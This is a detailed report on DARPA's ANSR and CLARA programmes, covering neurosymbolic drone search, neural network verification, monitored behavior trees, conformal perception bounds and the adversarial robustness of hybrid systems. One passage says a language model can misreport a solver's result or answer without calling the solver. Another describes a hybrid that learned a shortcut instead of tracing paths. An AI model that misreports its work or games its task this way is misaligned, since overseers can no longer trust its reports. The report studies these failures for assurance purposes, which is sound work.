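The largest gain came from fixing an ordinary geometry problem. The centre of a box around a partly hidden car may fall on a tree or the road behind it, which puts the car in the wrong place. YOLO-World had the same problem in the main comparison, so part of NEUSIS's large lead in F1 comes from a fix that would probably have helped the baseline too. Better or better-trained networks added another 16 points, and the world model and the tracker, the clearly symbolic additions, added about 11. These shares might have been different if the team had added the parts in another order. Every version also kept the program that the language model writes, so these tests don't measure how much that program helps.

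The symbolic parts look more important when performance is measured by the share of targets found. With NEUSIS's own planner, the world model and tracker together raised this share from 40.3% to 61.8%. A reduced world model that checked detections against the map but didn't combine sightings over time reached 59.8%. With the back-and-forth planner, however, the full world model made almost no difference. Cai and colleagues note that their planner's routes show cars from more directions, which gives the system better evidence. The world model therefore seems to help mainly when paired with a suitable planner, and separate tests of perception and manoeuvring would not have shown this.

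The world model began each mission with an accurate three-dimensional map of the neighbourhood's walls, trees and other fixed objects. A rule that cars can't be inside walls is only useful if the system knows where the walls are. If buildings had collapsed since the map was made, the rule could cause the system to reject a real car.

The team also tested its planner with perfect perception, in which the simulator reported every target within 25 metres. The drone found 20.8% of targets when it visited the search areas in random order, and 43.8% when it took account of the probability of finding a target in each. The constraint solver raised this to 53.5%, and the new method of covering an area added only one percentage point, so most of the gain came from deciding where to go. The planner could use the mission's probabilities without any training, which supports DARPA's idea that a system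 should be able to use background knowledge. But the baseline planner was also symbolic, so the test doesn't show whether symbolic planners are better than neural ones.

Cai and colleagues don't give the number of test missions or any margins of error, so a gap of one or two points could easily be chance. The large increase in targets found is more convincing, but it was measured only in simulation, and the team acknowledges that the system depends on accurate positions and maps.

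### Shrinking POMCP, a planner for uncertain searches

Researchers at Vanderbilt University, SRI and the University of Szeged built another complete system for the same kind of mission. *Shrinking POMCP* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) focuses on the system's planner. The paper models the search as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard mathematical model for making a series of decisions with incomplete information about the current situation. The drone knows its own position but not the targets' positions.

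It therefore keeps a belief map, which divides an area of 400 by 400 metres into 400 cells and gives the probability that each one contains a target. It uses Bayes' rule to update these probabilities with new observations. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a car is in a certain area, and the drone searches that area with a camera that would spot the car 80% of the time if it were there. If the drone sees nothing, the probability that the car is there falls to (0.4 × 0.2)/(0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6), or about 12%, and the probabilities for the other areas rise.

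Calculating the best possible route would take far too long, because the number of possible futures grows exponentially with the length of the plan. An existing method, partially observable Monte Carlo planning (POMCP), uses random samples instead:

1. The planner draws possible target locations from the belief map.
2. It simulates moves to the north, south, east or west and builds a tree of what might happen. The drone earns a reward for finding a target and, in some settings, a smaller one for visiting a promising new cell.
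3. At each branch, it tries the move a with the highest value of Q(b, a) + c√(log N(b)/N(b, a)). Q(b, a) is the estimated value of that move given the current beliefs b, N(b) counts the visits to that branch, and N(b, a) counts how often the planner has tried the move there. The constant c controls how strongly the formula favours moves that the planner has rarely tried.
4. After up to 3,000 repetitions, it chooses the move with the best estimated value.

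Standard POMCP then moves the drone by one cell and plans again. The new samples may put the target somewhere else, so the drone can turn back and forth. Shrinking POMCP instead returns a series of moves, which ends when the drone reaches a cell where the probability of a target is above a set threshold, or when the series reaches its maximum length. If the drone is in the south-west corner and the target is probably in the north-west, it can plan once and fly most of the way.

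Zhang and colleagues first compared Shrinking POMCP with standard POMCP, a back-and-forth "lawnmower" search and a greedy search that always moves to the most promising neighbouring cell. In a simplified two-dimensional simulator, they counted the decisions each method made before finding all the targets. With the best settings, Shrinking POMCP needed fewer decisions than the other methods, averaging 5.7 when the target could be anywhere, 11.3 when the belief map had one likely location, and 3.0 when it had three.

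Counting decisions favours Shrinking POMCP, because a flight across ten cells can be a single decision for it but takes ten with standard POMCP. The result shows that the drone has to stop and plan less often, which is useful on a small onboard computer, but not that it finds the targets sooner. When the target could be anywhere, the average ranged from 5.7 to 37.4 decisions depending on the settings, and the team used the best settings for its comparison.

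The three-dimensional tests used HAMERITT's simulator and more meaningful measures: how complete the common operating picture was, how accurate its reports were, and how long a change took to appear in it. On average, 81% of the new system's reports were correct, compared with 57% for a lawnmower search with YOLO-World. The new system's picture was also more complete and showed changes sooner, and in one illustrated run the system found all four target cars. The team ran several scenarios more than once but doesn't give the number of runs.

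Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to their search strategy, but the new system also had a different detector. SRI's perception component first finds objects of a general kind, such as cars, and then uses a model trained on images and text to check their attributes and relations. The accuracy of reports depends heavily on perception, and the team didn't test its planner with the old detector in three dimensions. In the NEUSIS tests, replacing only the baseline's perception system raised its F1 by 20 points, while replacing only the planner raised it by less than two. NEUSIS used a different planner, but its results make it likely that much of the new system's gain in accuracy came from SRI's detector.

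### How the results compare with DARPA's targets

Neither system came close to cutting errors tenfold. NEUSIS reduced the share of targets that the drone missed from 70% to 38%, a factor of 1.8. The Vanderbilt system reduced the share of incorrect reports from 43% to 19%, a factor of 2.3. NEUSIS's final-report F1 was almost 12 times the baseline's, but mostly because the baseline scored so low, partly due to its crude way of locating cars. The baselines may also have been easier to beat than the one DARPA had in mind, a drone flown remotely by a person with help from machine learning, since a human pilot would probably not sweep back and forth while ignoring a likely hiding place.

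The published scores don't show whether either system met the 5% target, because that requires comparing the same system's results before and after a change to the scene. HAMERITT can provide both results, but the NEUSIS scores are averages over all the test missions. A system that finds 62% of targets overall might find 80% in clear weather and 40% in fog, or 62% in both.

The scores also don't measure safety, so an unsafe drone could do well on all of them. Both systems plan routes around obstacles and forbidden zones, but neither team reports how often its drone hit something or entered a forbidden zone. ANSR's assurance teams worked on safety with proofs and monitors.

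Both papers date from 2024, around the planned end of Phase 1, so they are weak evidence about what the program achieved later. *Complex Autonomous UAV Task Execution and Decision-Making With s(CASP)* (Kimbrell, Tudor and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar project that uses written logical rules to control a simulated drone. It doesn't show what ANSR achieved later, because it doesn't mention ANSR and its simulator gives the drone perfect information about its surroundings.

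No results for the program as a whole seem to be public. Two web searches, one for an evaluation by the Applied Physics Laboratory and one for results from Phase 2 or the live exercise, found nothing. DARPA's budget books usually describe a program's accomplishments, but five searches didn't find the June 2025 volume that Forecast International used for ANSR's funding figures. These searches didn't cover news archives, so they may have missed something. On the original timetable, Phase 3 runs until January 2027, and the live exercise may not have taken place yet.

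## What evidence of safety did ANSR's assurance work produce?

ANSR's assurance teams had to provide evidence of safety, which the drone search scores do not include. They probably could not analyse everything a system might do, so DARPA asked them for an assured region and an estimate of the risk outside it.

### Mapping the assured region

The task has four steps:

1. **Translate the system.** The team turns the combination of networks and symbols into a form that formal tools can analyse, such as a state machine or a set of equations with bounded errors.
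2. **Find the assured region.** The tools search for proofs that the translated system meets its specification, and record where they succeed.
3. **Compare it with the mission.** The team checks the assured region against the "expected mission region", the situations that the mission's specifications imply the drone will meet.
4. **Deal with the gap.** The team changes the specification or the system to enlarge the assured region, and estimates the risk in whatever remains outside it.

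Suppose a team proves that a drone stays at least 2 m from buildings when it flies at 6 m/s in winds of up to 8 m/s, but the mission may bring winds of 12 m/s. The engineers could make the drone fly more slowly in strong wind or relax the specification to 1 m. If neither is enough, they have to estimate the remaining risk. If 10% of flights meet winds above 8 m/s, and at most 3% of those flights end in a collision, strong wind adds at most 0.3 percentage points to the collision risk per flight. The 3% figure would have to come from tests, so its accuracy would depend on how well the tests match real flights.

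The translation has to match the real system, which is harder for a hybrid because its parts feed into one another. A small error in the network can change the symbolic reasoning, which then changes what the network does next. The specifications also change from mission to mission, so a team can't reuse one analysis for all of them.

DARPA left the choice of methods open. Neural network verification, model checking with run-time monitors, and conformal prediction can each supply part of the map.

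### Proving properties of a neural network

A network verifier takes a network, a set of inputs and a property the outputs should have. It returns a proof or a counterexample, or no answer if it runs out of time.

One example is a network with one input x between 0 and 1 and two units, a = max(0, 2x − 1) and b = max(0, x). Its output is y = a − b, which must stay between −0.75 and 0.5 to meet the specification.

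The simplest method passes ranges through the network. Both a and b lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between −1 and 1. This range is too wide to prove the specification, even though the specification is true. The method doesn't account for a and b depending on the same x, so it allows a = 1 and b = 0 together, which would require x to be 1 and 0 at once.

A better method, linear bound propagation, expresses the bounds in terms of x. Here b always equals x. The graph of a never rises above the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so a ≤ x. Therefore y ≤ x − x = 0, which proves the upper limit. For the lower limit, the tool can use a ≥ α(2x − 1) for any α between 0 and 1. With α = 0 this gives y ≥ −x, which can be as low as −1. With α = 0.5 it gives y ≥ (x − 0.5) − x = −0.5, which completes the proof.

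On larger networks, even the best choice of α may leave the bounds too loose. The tool then has to split the problem into cases according to which units are on or off, and calculate bounds for each.

The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, combines these methods. It uses gradient ascent to choose the values of α, splits cases when necessary, and runs many calculations in parallel on a graphics processor (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

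### What the verifiers can handle

VNN-COMP has compared such tools every year since 2020. Researchers at Vanderbilt help organise it and enter their own tools, but the competition is open to all and does not test ANSR's drones. Each question consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, nothing if it runs out of time, and −150 for a wrong answer.

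The competition is growing. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of questions. In 2026 there were 13 tools and 30 sets, with 3,618 questions about 553 networks. Many of the questions are about whether a classifier gives the same label after any small change to an image. Others concern the stability of a controller or the output of an aircraft collision-avoidance network. A new specification format can also express rules that compare several runs of a network, such as "a closer obstacle never lowers the alarm".

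The networks in the 2026 competition range from about 100 weights to 138 million, but the tools can't answer every question about them. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2023), in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*, give detailed results for several sets that were still in use in 2026:

| Network | Weights | Questions | Best valid result in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
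| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 proofs, 47 counterexamples |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 79 proofs |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.7 million | 45 | 42 counterexamples |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 15 proofs |

How hard a network is to verify depends on more than its number of weights. The best tool answered most of the questions about VGGNet16, but fewer than half of those about transformers with less than a thousandth as many weights. Transformers multiply together values that both depend on the input, so fixing which units are on or off doesn't reduce them to linear arithmetic. The traffic sign result was useful because it showed that most of the properties people hoped for were false.

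A proof is also only as reliable as the software that produces it. In 2023 the tool Marabou reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions. The α,β-CROWN team later found that an optimisation program Marabou relied on could wrongly report that no counterexample existed. The competition's scoring can miss such errors, because the organisers usually don't know the right answers. They reject a false proof only if another tool produces a valid counterexample.

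Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so a network whose output is very close to a limit may cross it on one machine and not on another. In 2026 the organisers stopped accepting counterexamples slightly outside the permitted inputs, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that no rule fully settles such borderline cases.

The larger problem for a drone is that VNN-COMP mostly checks single decisions. Sasaki and colleagues draw this distinction in the 2026 report of a related competition, ARCH-COMP, which checks networks inside moving systems. A proof about a flight has to cover the whole sequence of steering commands, because a network might pass every test of its individual commands and still guide a drone into a wall over twenty of them.

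### Behavior trees with monitors

A behavior tree can control such a sequence. It is a diagram of checks and actions that a robot works through from the top at regular intervals. A "sequence" node runs its branches in order and stops if one fails. A "selector" node tries its branches in order until one works, so it can hold a preferred action and its fallbacks. Behavior trees were first used to control video game characters and are now common in robotics.

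Serbinowska, Tumlin and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Behavior Trees with Contingency Monitors*, extended a Vanderbilt tool called BehaVerify so that a tree can respond when it is about to break a rule. The user supplies the tree and a rule in linear temporal logic, which adds words such as "always", "next" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. The software then does two things:

- It turns the rule into a monitor, a small automaton that follows the robot's behaviour and reports after each step whether the rule is satisfied, broken or still undecided. The tree can use this report to choose its next action.
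- It translates the tree and monitor together into a model for nuXmv, a model checker. This program examines every sequence of steps the model allows, and either proves that a specification holds or returns a sequence that violates it.

The work began with a drone in a simulated neighbourhood. The team had divided the area into squares and verified a controller on the assumption that the drone never moved more than one square at a time. The drone had to fly slowly to meet this assumption, and when it flew faster, it could hit obstacles or fail to reach its destination.

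In the team's simplified version, the drone normally moves two squares per step. One monitor checks whether the move would end on an obstacle, and the other checks whether the drone is about to reverse direction. If either reports a violation, the drone moves only one square. The second monitor prevents endless loops. Without it, a drone whose destination is one square to the south would fly two squares south, then two squares north, and keep overshooting. The monitor shortens the move north to one square, so the drone arrives.

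The ban on full-speed reversals is a substitute for the rule "the drone eventually reaches its destination". A monitor could never report a violation of that rule, since the drone might still arrive later, but it can check for reversals at every step. The ban corrects only this particular flaw, and the team doesn't claim that it would guarantee arrival for any other controller.

With both monitors in place, nuXmv proved that the drone avoids the obstacles. When the first monitor was removed, nuXmv found a sequence that ends in a crash. When only the second was removed, it found a sequence in which the drone goes back and forth forever. Proving that the drone always arrives was much harder. It took about 25 minutes on a nine-by-nine grid, the easiest case, and the team did not complete the proof for any other grid.

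This partly answers DARPA's complaint that fallbacks spoil missions, because the drone loses one square of progress per intervention and can fly fast the rest of the time. But the proof assumes that the drone knows where the obstacles are, stays at a fixed height, and moves exactly one or two squares. A gust of wind or an error in the drone's position estimate could break the last assumption. The team also describes the gain in speed without measuring it, so the size of the benefit in the more realistic simulator is unknown.

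The work by Serbinowska and colleagues is likely linked to ANSR, but this is unconfirmed. They acknowledge DARPA contract FA8750-23-C-0518, along with the National Science Foundation and the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, but do not name the DARPA program. Vanderbilt was one of ANSR's assurance teams at the time.

### Bounding perception errors with conformal prediction

A proof about a drone's flight requires a limit on how wrong the drone's perception can be. Conformal prediction estimates this limit from data. A proof about the network alone cannot provide it, because nobody has an exact mathematical description of every image a camera might record.

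Suppose a team measures the distance between a network's position estimate and the true position once on each of 99 test flights, then sorts these errors from smallest to largest. For a target of 95%, the team takes the error at rank ⌈(99 + 1) × 0.95⌉ = 95, where the brackets mean rounding up. If that error is 1.9 m, the team can say that the error on the next flight will be at most 1.9 m with a probability of at least 95%.

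With the new error included there are 100 errors, and the new one is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 95% chance of being among the smallest 95. This works for any network, however large, and needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. Higher targets need more data. A target of 99.9% requires at least 999 errors, and 99.9999% requires at least 999,999.

This guarantee assumes that the old and new errors are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Distribution shift violates this assumption. For example, if errors in clear weather are spread evenly between 0 and 2 m, the bound is about 1.9 m. If fog then spreads them evenly between 0 and 4 m, the bound will hold on only about 48% of foggy flights, and the calculation will give the operator no warning. The guarantee is also an average over flights, so even without a shift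 the bound may fail much more often in one part of a city than in another.

Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025) combined this method with formal proof in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*. They tested the combination on Mountain Car, a standard simulated problem in which a car with a weak engine has to climb a hill. A network estimates the car's position from an image, and a controller decides how to accelerate. The work shows what such methods can do, but it is not a result of ANSR because the National Science Foundation funded it.

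The team's method has three stages:

1. It divides the track into regions, since the network makes larger errors in some places than in others.
2. For each region, it takes the largest error from each recorded run and applies the conformal rule. With M regions, it allows each a failure probability of 5%/M, so that the total cannot exceed 5%.
3. It passes these limits to a program called Verisig, which calculates every position the car could reach at each of 90 steps if the errors stay within them.

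The result is a series of ranges that contain the car's whole path with a probability of at least 95%. With a single limit for the whole track, the widest range was 0.939, almost the distance from the start to the goal, so it would rule out very little. An earlier method that sets a separate limit for each time step reduced this to 0.225. The new method reached 0.115 with seven regions, but took about 87 minutes to run, compared with 17 for the earlier method.

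The experiment also shows that the method can cope with a shift that is already present during calibration. The network was trained on images with altered contrast, and the team blurred the images in both the calibration runs, which it used to calculate the limits, and the test runs. The network made larger errors, but the limits accounted for them because calibration included the blur. A shift after calibration would still invalidate the guarantee. A new controller could too, since it might take the car through different positions. Waite and colleagues leave that problem and the move from simulation to reality for future work. They also gave the controller the car's true speed, which a real system would have to estimate.

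### Are hybrid systems harder to fool?

ANSR's hypothesis predicts that hybrid systems are more robust to begin with, which would reduce the need for these methods. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory tested this prediction independently of ANSR, using its own research budget. *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms* (Richards, Yaros and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary networks with hybrids built in Scallop, a programming language for logical rules that lets training signals pass through the rules to the network.

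In one task, both systems had to add up several handwritten digits. The ordinary network learned the whole task from examples. In the hybrid, a network estimated the probability of each digit and a written program did the addition. Both systems read the images with the same kind of network.

The researchers then attacked each system, using full knowledge of its internals to calculate tiny input changes meant to cause errors. For the digits, they changed each pixel by at most 3% of its range. The table shows the accuracy before the attack and the share of it lost to the attack. All the hybrids in the table used the three most probable proofs of each answer.

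| Task | Accuracy: network | Accuracy: hybrid | Lost to attack: network | Lost to attack: hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two digits | 98.4% | 98.6% | 8.0% | 4.5% |
| Add five digits | 28.3% | 96.3% | 99.1% | 10.4% |
| Count the 3s and 4s among five digits | 97.5% | 98.1% | 31.4% | 9.0% |
| Classify everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 77.2% | 71.3% | 97.2% | 94.3% |
| Identify leaves | 86.3% | 81.8% | 60.0% | 70.5% |
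| Trace a path between dots (Pathfinder) | 72.6% | 73.4% | 71.3% | 99.0% |
| Recognise spoken words | 86.2% | 84.8% | 66.4% | 86.9% |

The hybrids did much better when the rule was exact arithmetic. The counting task is the fairest evidence, because the two systems were about equally accurate before the attack, whereas the ordinary network never learned to add five digits. On leaves, paths and speech, the hybrids were easier to fool. The systems differed less under random damage such as blur or fog. The hybrid lost 14.5% of its accuracy on the counting task and the network lost 27.8%, but on everyday objects and leaves the difference was about one percentage point or less.

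The claim that background knowledge can replace data also held only for some tasks. With 5% of the training data, the hybrid added three digits correctly 91.7% of the time, compared with 17.8% for the network. On everyday objects, with the same share of the data, the network scored 41.1% and the hybrid 30.1%.

The Pathfinder result is the most worrying for assurance. The hybrid was supposed to find dots and the links between them, and a program would then work out whether a path existed. When the researchers plotted its symbols, they found that it had learned to switch a single dot on or off to produce the right answer, without tracing the path. A verifier could have proved that the program reasons correctly about dots and links, but the proof would not have shown whether those dots and links matched the picture. However, the researchers could see the shortcut because the system had symbols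 to plot, and the same fault would have been harder to find in an ordinary network.

The study tested one programming language on small problems, and none of its systems had a shield or came from an ANSR team. It is still good evidence against assuming that a hybrid system is robust because it contains rules. Engineers have to check that the rules suit the task and that the symbols match what the sensors record.

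### Joining the evidence

ANSR inherited its assurance-case framework from Assured Autonomy. DARPA asked the new teams to combine different kinds of evidence in it and to quantify the remaining risk. For example, the top claim might be that a drone won't hit a building during a search. A conformal bound might support the claim that the drone's position error stays below 1.9 m on at least 95% of flights. Test data might show that the wind stays within the limits of the mathematical model on at least 99% of flights. A model checker might then prove that the drone avoids every building if both conditions hold.

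The two conditions fail on at most 5% and 1% of flights, so at least one fails on at most 6%, and the proof covers the other 94% or more. Adding the limits is valid even if the failures are related. Multiplying 0.95 by 0.99 gives a slightly higher figure, 94.05%, but assumes the failures are independent, and a storm could cause both at once. The 6% is a limit on how often the drone leaves the assured region, not a crash rate, and the team still has to estimate what happens outside that region.

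The pieces of evidence also have to be consistent with each other. If the model checker assumes that the drone is always in its estimated square, a position error of 1.9 m may invalidate the proof, in which case the team has to repeat it with a wider margin around each obstacle. Waite and colleagues avoided this problem by passing their error limits directly to the program that calculated the car's path. None of the studies described here does the same for a complete ANSR drone or maps its assured region for a city mission.

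The red team at the Applied Physics Laboratory then attacks the finished argument. DARPA wanted the team to try to deceive the learned components and to consider the whole expected mission region. A single failure inside the supposedly assured region would show that some claim or assumption is false. If the team finds none, the argument is stronger but still unproven, because the next mission may bring a situation that nobody tested.

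Some of what DARPA wanted has no specification precise enough for any of these methods. A program can check whether a drone came within 2 m of a wall, but it can't check in the same way whether the drone was right to label a person hostile, because that depends on what the person intended. A team could measure how often the drone's labels agree with those of human experts, but the resulting bound would cover only that agreement, and the experts may be wrong too.

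## What does the 2026 program CLARA ask for that ANSR did not?

DARPA wants CLARA's teams to make automated reasoning part of how a learned component trains and how it produces each answer, whereas ANSR's teams could choose how to connect neural networks with symbolic reasoning. DARPA set this requirement because, in its view, companies attach reasoning tools to finished language models and get only weak assurance.

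DARPA (2026) explained in its answers to applicants' questions that a model with an attached tool typically sends requests to an outside reasoning system. Suppose a planner asks a language model whether a convoy has enough fuel to reach a depot. The model translates the question into equations, a solver works out the answer, and the model reports it. Even if the solver handles the equations correctly, the model can leave a closed bridge out of them, misreport the result, or answer without calling the solver.

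DARPA offers little evidence that built-in reasoning would do better than attached tools. In his slides for applicants, CLARA's program manager, Grosof, cites two 2025 papers on weaknesses in the step-by-step reasoning of language models, but no experiment that compares the two designs.

### What counts as assurance

The solicitation defines assurance as "verifiability with strong explainability to humans", according to Intelligence Community News' *DARPA seeks CLARA concepts*. This assurance must rest on automated logical proofs and on logical building blocks that people have vetted. Verifiability means a computer can check an output by constructing a proof of it. Explainability means people can follow the proof, ideally including subject experts who know nothing about logic or machine learning. They should also be able to find the rule responsible for a bad answer and edit it.

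ANSR considered a system trustworthy if it was robust to changing conditions and adversaries, had an assurance case combining many kinds of evidence, and behaved predictably relative to a specification. CLARA's definition focuses on the reasoning behind each answer. A network guarded by a verified shield could count as safe in ANSR even if nobody could explain its choices, but it would probably not satisfy CLARA. A system could also supply a readable proof with every answer and still lack the robustness ANSR required, for example by making many mistakes in fog.

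Grosof points to a 2015 pilot that he led, in which a rule-based system checked compliance with Regulation W, a US banking regulation. The system was roughly 1,000 times faster and a million times cheaper per additional check than the mostly manual process of the time, with about a hundredth of the false alarm rate. But a banking regulation already consists of written rules, so the pilot is weak evidence for cases where the facts come from a neural network.

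It is also unclear how DARPA will check whether people understand the proofs. The program limits the "unfolding expansion" of an explanation to ten, which seems to mean that opening up one step reveals at most ten more. DARPA told applicants that research teams should not need to plan for the ethics review required for experiments on people. The program's independent evaluators might run such experiments, but a team could apparently meet the requirement without showing that a compliance officer understood the proof.

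### A rule that depends on a network

CLARA allows learning methods including neural networks (language models among them), Bayesian models, reinforcement learning, and generalized additive models, which add up a separate curve for each input. The reasoning methods include logic programs, classical logic, and answer set programs, which search for sets of conclusions that satisfy all the rules. Teams can train new models or combine existing ones, but DARPA won't supply a model. Applicants also shouldn't assume they will be given the rules, since learning rules from data is part of the research.

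DARPA wants teams to compose these methods in a hierarchy, so that the output of one subsystem becomes a fact or a probability in the reasoning of another. One of Grosof's examples is a targeting system that combines sensors with rules of engagement, including a rule against attacking a target too close to a school bus. A small logic program could express this rule as follows, with an invented limit of 200 m:

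```
near_bus(T)   :- school_bus(X), distance(T, X, D), D < 200.
prohibited(T) :- near_bus(T).
permitted(T)  :- military_target(T), not prohibited(T).
```

The sign ":-" means "if", and the capital letters stand for any object or number. A neural network supplies the predicate school_bus by looking at images, and the system accepts an object as a bus if the network gives it a probability of at least 50%. Suppose truck 7 is a military target, object 12 is 140 m away from it, and the network is 97% confident that object 12 is a school bus. The user would see this proof:

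- An attack on truck 7 is prohibited, because truck 7 is near a school bus.
  - Object 12 is a school bus (neural network, 97%).
  - Object 12 is 140 m from truck 7 (position sensors).
  - 140 m is less than 200 m.

Now suppose the bus is white and half hidden by a tree, and the network gives it a probability of only 3%. The program can no longer prove that the attack is prohibited, and it treats any attack as not prohibited unless it can prove otherwise. Because truck 7 is a military target, the program concludes that the attack is permitted. Every step of this proof is valid, even though there is a school bus 140 m from the target.

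An engineer who reads the proof can improve the rule. A safer version would permit an attack only if the network gives every object within 200 m less than a 0.1% probability of being a bus, which would prevent this attack. It would still fail if the network gave the bus a probability of 0.01% or didn't detect it. The proof shows that the rule depends on the network, but it doesn't make the network more accurate.

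One applicant similarly objected that probabilistic reasoning gives guarantees only if the network's probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that about 97% of the objects it labels "97% bus" really are buses. The applicant also asked how likely it would have to be that terrorists were using a school before a school bus could be allowed inside an attack target. DARPA replied that CLARA's systems should report information about their probabilities, such as upper and lower bounds. A commander who saw a range of 1% to 40% would know not to rely on an estimate of 3%. But the system has to calculate that range from data too, and DARPA didn't say who should choose the threshold. When another applicant asked who would connect the networks' outputs to the logical symbols, DARPA answered only that the teams' techniques "could" address this.

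Tight integration does let the rules help train the network. DeepProbLog, a language Grosof uses as an example, trains probabilistic rules and neural networks together. Suppose two objects lie within 200 m of a target, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2 of being a bus. If these are independent, the probability that at least one is a bus is 1 − (0.7 × 0.8) = 0.44. An expert has labelled the scene "prohibited", so the result should have been close to 1.

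A small increase in the first probability raises the result by 0.8 times as much, and a small increase in the second raises it by 0.7 times as much. Training uses these numbers to adjust the network's weights so that both probabilities rise. Over many scenes, the network can learn to recognise buses even though none of the labels are for buses. But the label doesn't identify which object was the bus, so the network might learn to respond to bus shelters instead, a shortcut like the one in Richards and colleagues' path-tracing hybrid.

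### Why the reasoning must finish in polynomial time

DARPA requires computing time to grow no faster than a polynomial in the size of the input, such as n² or n³. With 100 facts, n³ is a million steps, whereas 2ⁿ is more than 10³⁰, too many for any computer to finish. The limit rules out exponential growth of this kind, but a polynomial computation can still be slow, since n³ for a million facts is 10¹⁸ steps.

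Probability is one source of these explosions. Grosof gives the example of 600 statements that may each be true or false. Fully describing how they depend on one another takes about 2⁶⁰⁰ numbers, one for each combination. If the statements fall into 60 independent groups of ten, the system needs only 60 × 2¹⁰, or 61,440. This smaller number isn't enough if the groups depend on one another, as they would if, for example, they described different cameras in the same fog.

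An applicant pointed out that the structure is often unknown, and that learning it might take as long as solving the original problem. DARPA agreed that learning the structure would be one of the program's technical challenges, but didn't accept that this would necessarily make the computation intractable again.

The other source is search. Suppose an answer set program contains two rules, "take the north road if you don't take the south road" and "take the south road if you don't take the north road". Together they create a choice with two solutions, one for each road. Thirty such choices give about a billion combinations, and when other rules restrict which combinations are allowed, the program may have to search through a large share of them. The ability to express choices makes answer sets good for scheduling and planning, but the search is slow in the worst case.

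The "well-founded" interpretation of the same rules takes less computation, as DARPA noted in the solicitation for CODORD, a related program. It marks both roads "undefined" instead of exploring the alternatives. A team that adopts it can't express a search for a combination that works. Answer set programs are still on CLARA's list, but teams that use them will have to restrict what the programs can express or settle for approximate answers.

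Grosof suggests extending this idea with restraint, a technique in which a system gives some statements the value "undefined" to limit its reasoning. He hopes this will make richer kinds of logic practical to compute, including rules about other rules. Users would have to accept that the system sometimes returns "undefined" for a question that has an answer. In the targeting example, engineers would also need to ensure that the weapon stays inactive when "permitted" is undefined.

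### The case for attached tools

Attaching a tool has practical advantages. A developer can replace the language model with a better one and keep the same solver. Many developers have no access to the weights of the model they use, so they can't train it through a set of rules. A proof that passes a check by a reliable program can also be trusted even if the model that suggested it is unreliable.

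DARPA is funding similar work through Intrinsic Market Resilience, a program that opened for proposals in September 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *DARPA IMR program targets weaknesses in market designs*. In a preliminary study, researchers wrote a formal model of about 10% of Nasdaq's order processing and conjectured that the order book contains only orders that can be executed. A reasoning engine found counterexamples. A language model then added assumptions so that the analysis wouldn't stop at trivial flaws. The team eventually found a rule change that removed the problem, and proved the conjecture for the repaired version.

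The language model couldn't make that proof invalid, because a separate engine did the reasoning. But it could make the proof irrelevant by adding an assumption that is false in the real market, much as a network can undermine a valid proof by failing to detect a bus. People can inspect a short list of assumptions, but not every image that a targeting system will classify. Attached tools therefore seem well suited to problems that people can write down exactly, such as market rules or software. CLARA's approach is more useful when the facts are uncertain and come from sensors.

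DARPA's complaint also applies more strongly to some attached tools than to others. A language model that decides when to call a solver can skip the check, but not if the surrounding software blocks every action until a checker approves it, as Revel's monitor does for a controller. Constrained generation, which restricts the words a language model can produce, can also enforce rules without rebuilding the model.

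### Metrics, money and schedule

CLARA could provide some evidence on this dispute, because one of its six metrics compares the new systems with ones built in the traditional way. Grosof lists these requirements:

| Metric | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | Fully verifiable, with no more errors than the best existing system | Same |
| Methods combined | At least one learning and one reasoning method | At least two learning methods and one reasoning method |
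| Computing time | Polynomial when producing answers | Polynomial in training as well |
| Reliability on the whole task | Better than the best existing system | Same |
| Training data needed | Not measured | Less than the best existing system |
| Shared software library | Works with every team's tools in test combinations | Same |

These targets are numerically less demanding than ANSR's tenfold improvement, since any improvement in reliability would count. CLARA has no equivalent of ANSR's 5% limit on performance lost when a scene changes, although its reliability tests include unusual cases. Each team also proposes its own task, data and existing systems for comparison, so a team could choose an easy baseline. The independent evaluators check the results and set their own problems for two hackathons, but hackathon performance is only part of one metric.

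Grosof expects to measure reliability with AUROC or something similar. AUROC is the probability that a system gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive case than to a randomly chosen negative one. It depends only on the order of the scores, so halving all of them would not change it. In the targeting example, halving the scores would lower a bus's probability from 80% to 40%, below the 50% threshold, and remove its protection. AUROC would therefore not detect the calibration problem that the applicant raised.

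CLARA's first phase lasts 15 months and its second lasts nine, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program*. Teams in the first technical area develop the new systems, and teams in the second build the library that connects them. No organisation can win awards in both areas, according to the same magazine's *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning*.

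CLARA limits each award to $2 million over the two phases, including up to $60,000 in hackathon prizes. ANSR's awards were larger in total. The TrinityNS award was $6.4 million over four years, according to West Point, which received $1 million of it. UCLA Samueli's *UCLA Computer Scientist Receives $2.8M DARPA Grant to Demonstrate New AI Model* (2024) reports a three-year ANSR award of $2.8 million, slightly less per year than CLARA's maximum.

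DARPA expects CLARA teams to release their software and algorithms as open source, and strongly prefers that they use open data. *DARPA Is Funding AI You Can Actually Prove Works* (Almeida, 2026) names the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial reuse, but calls it mandatory in one passage and preferred in another.

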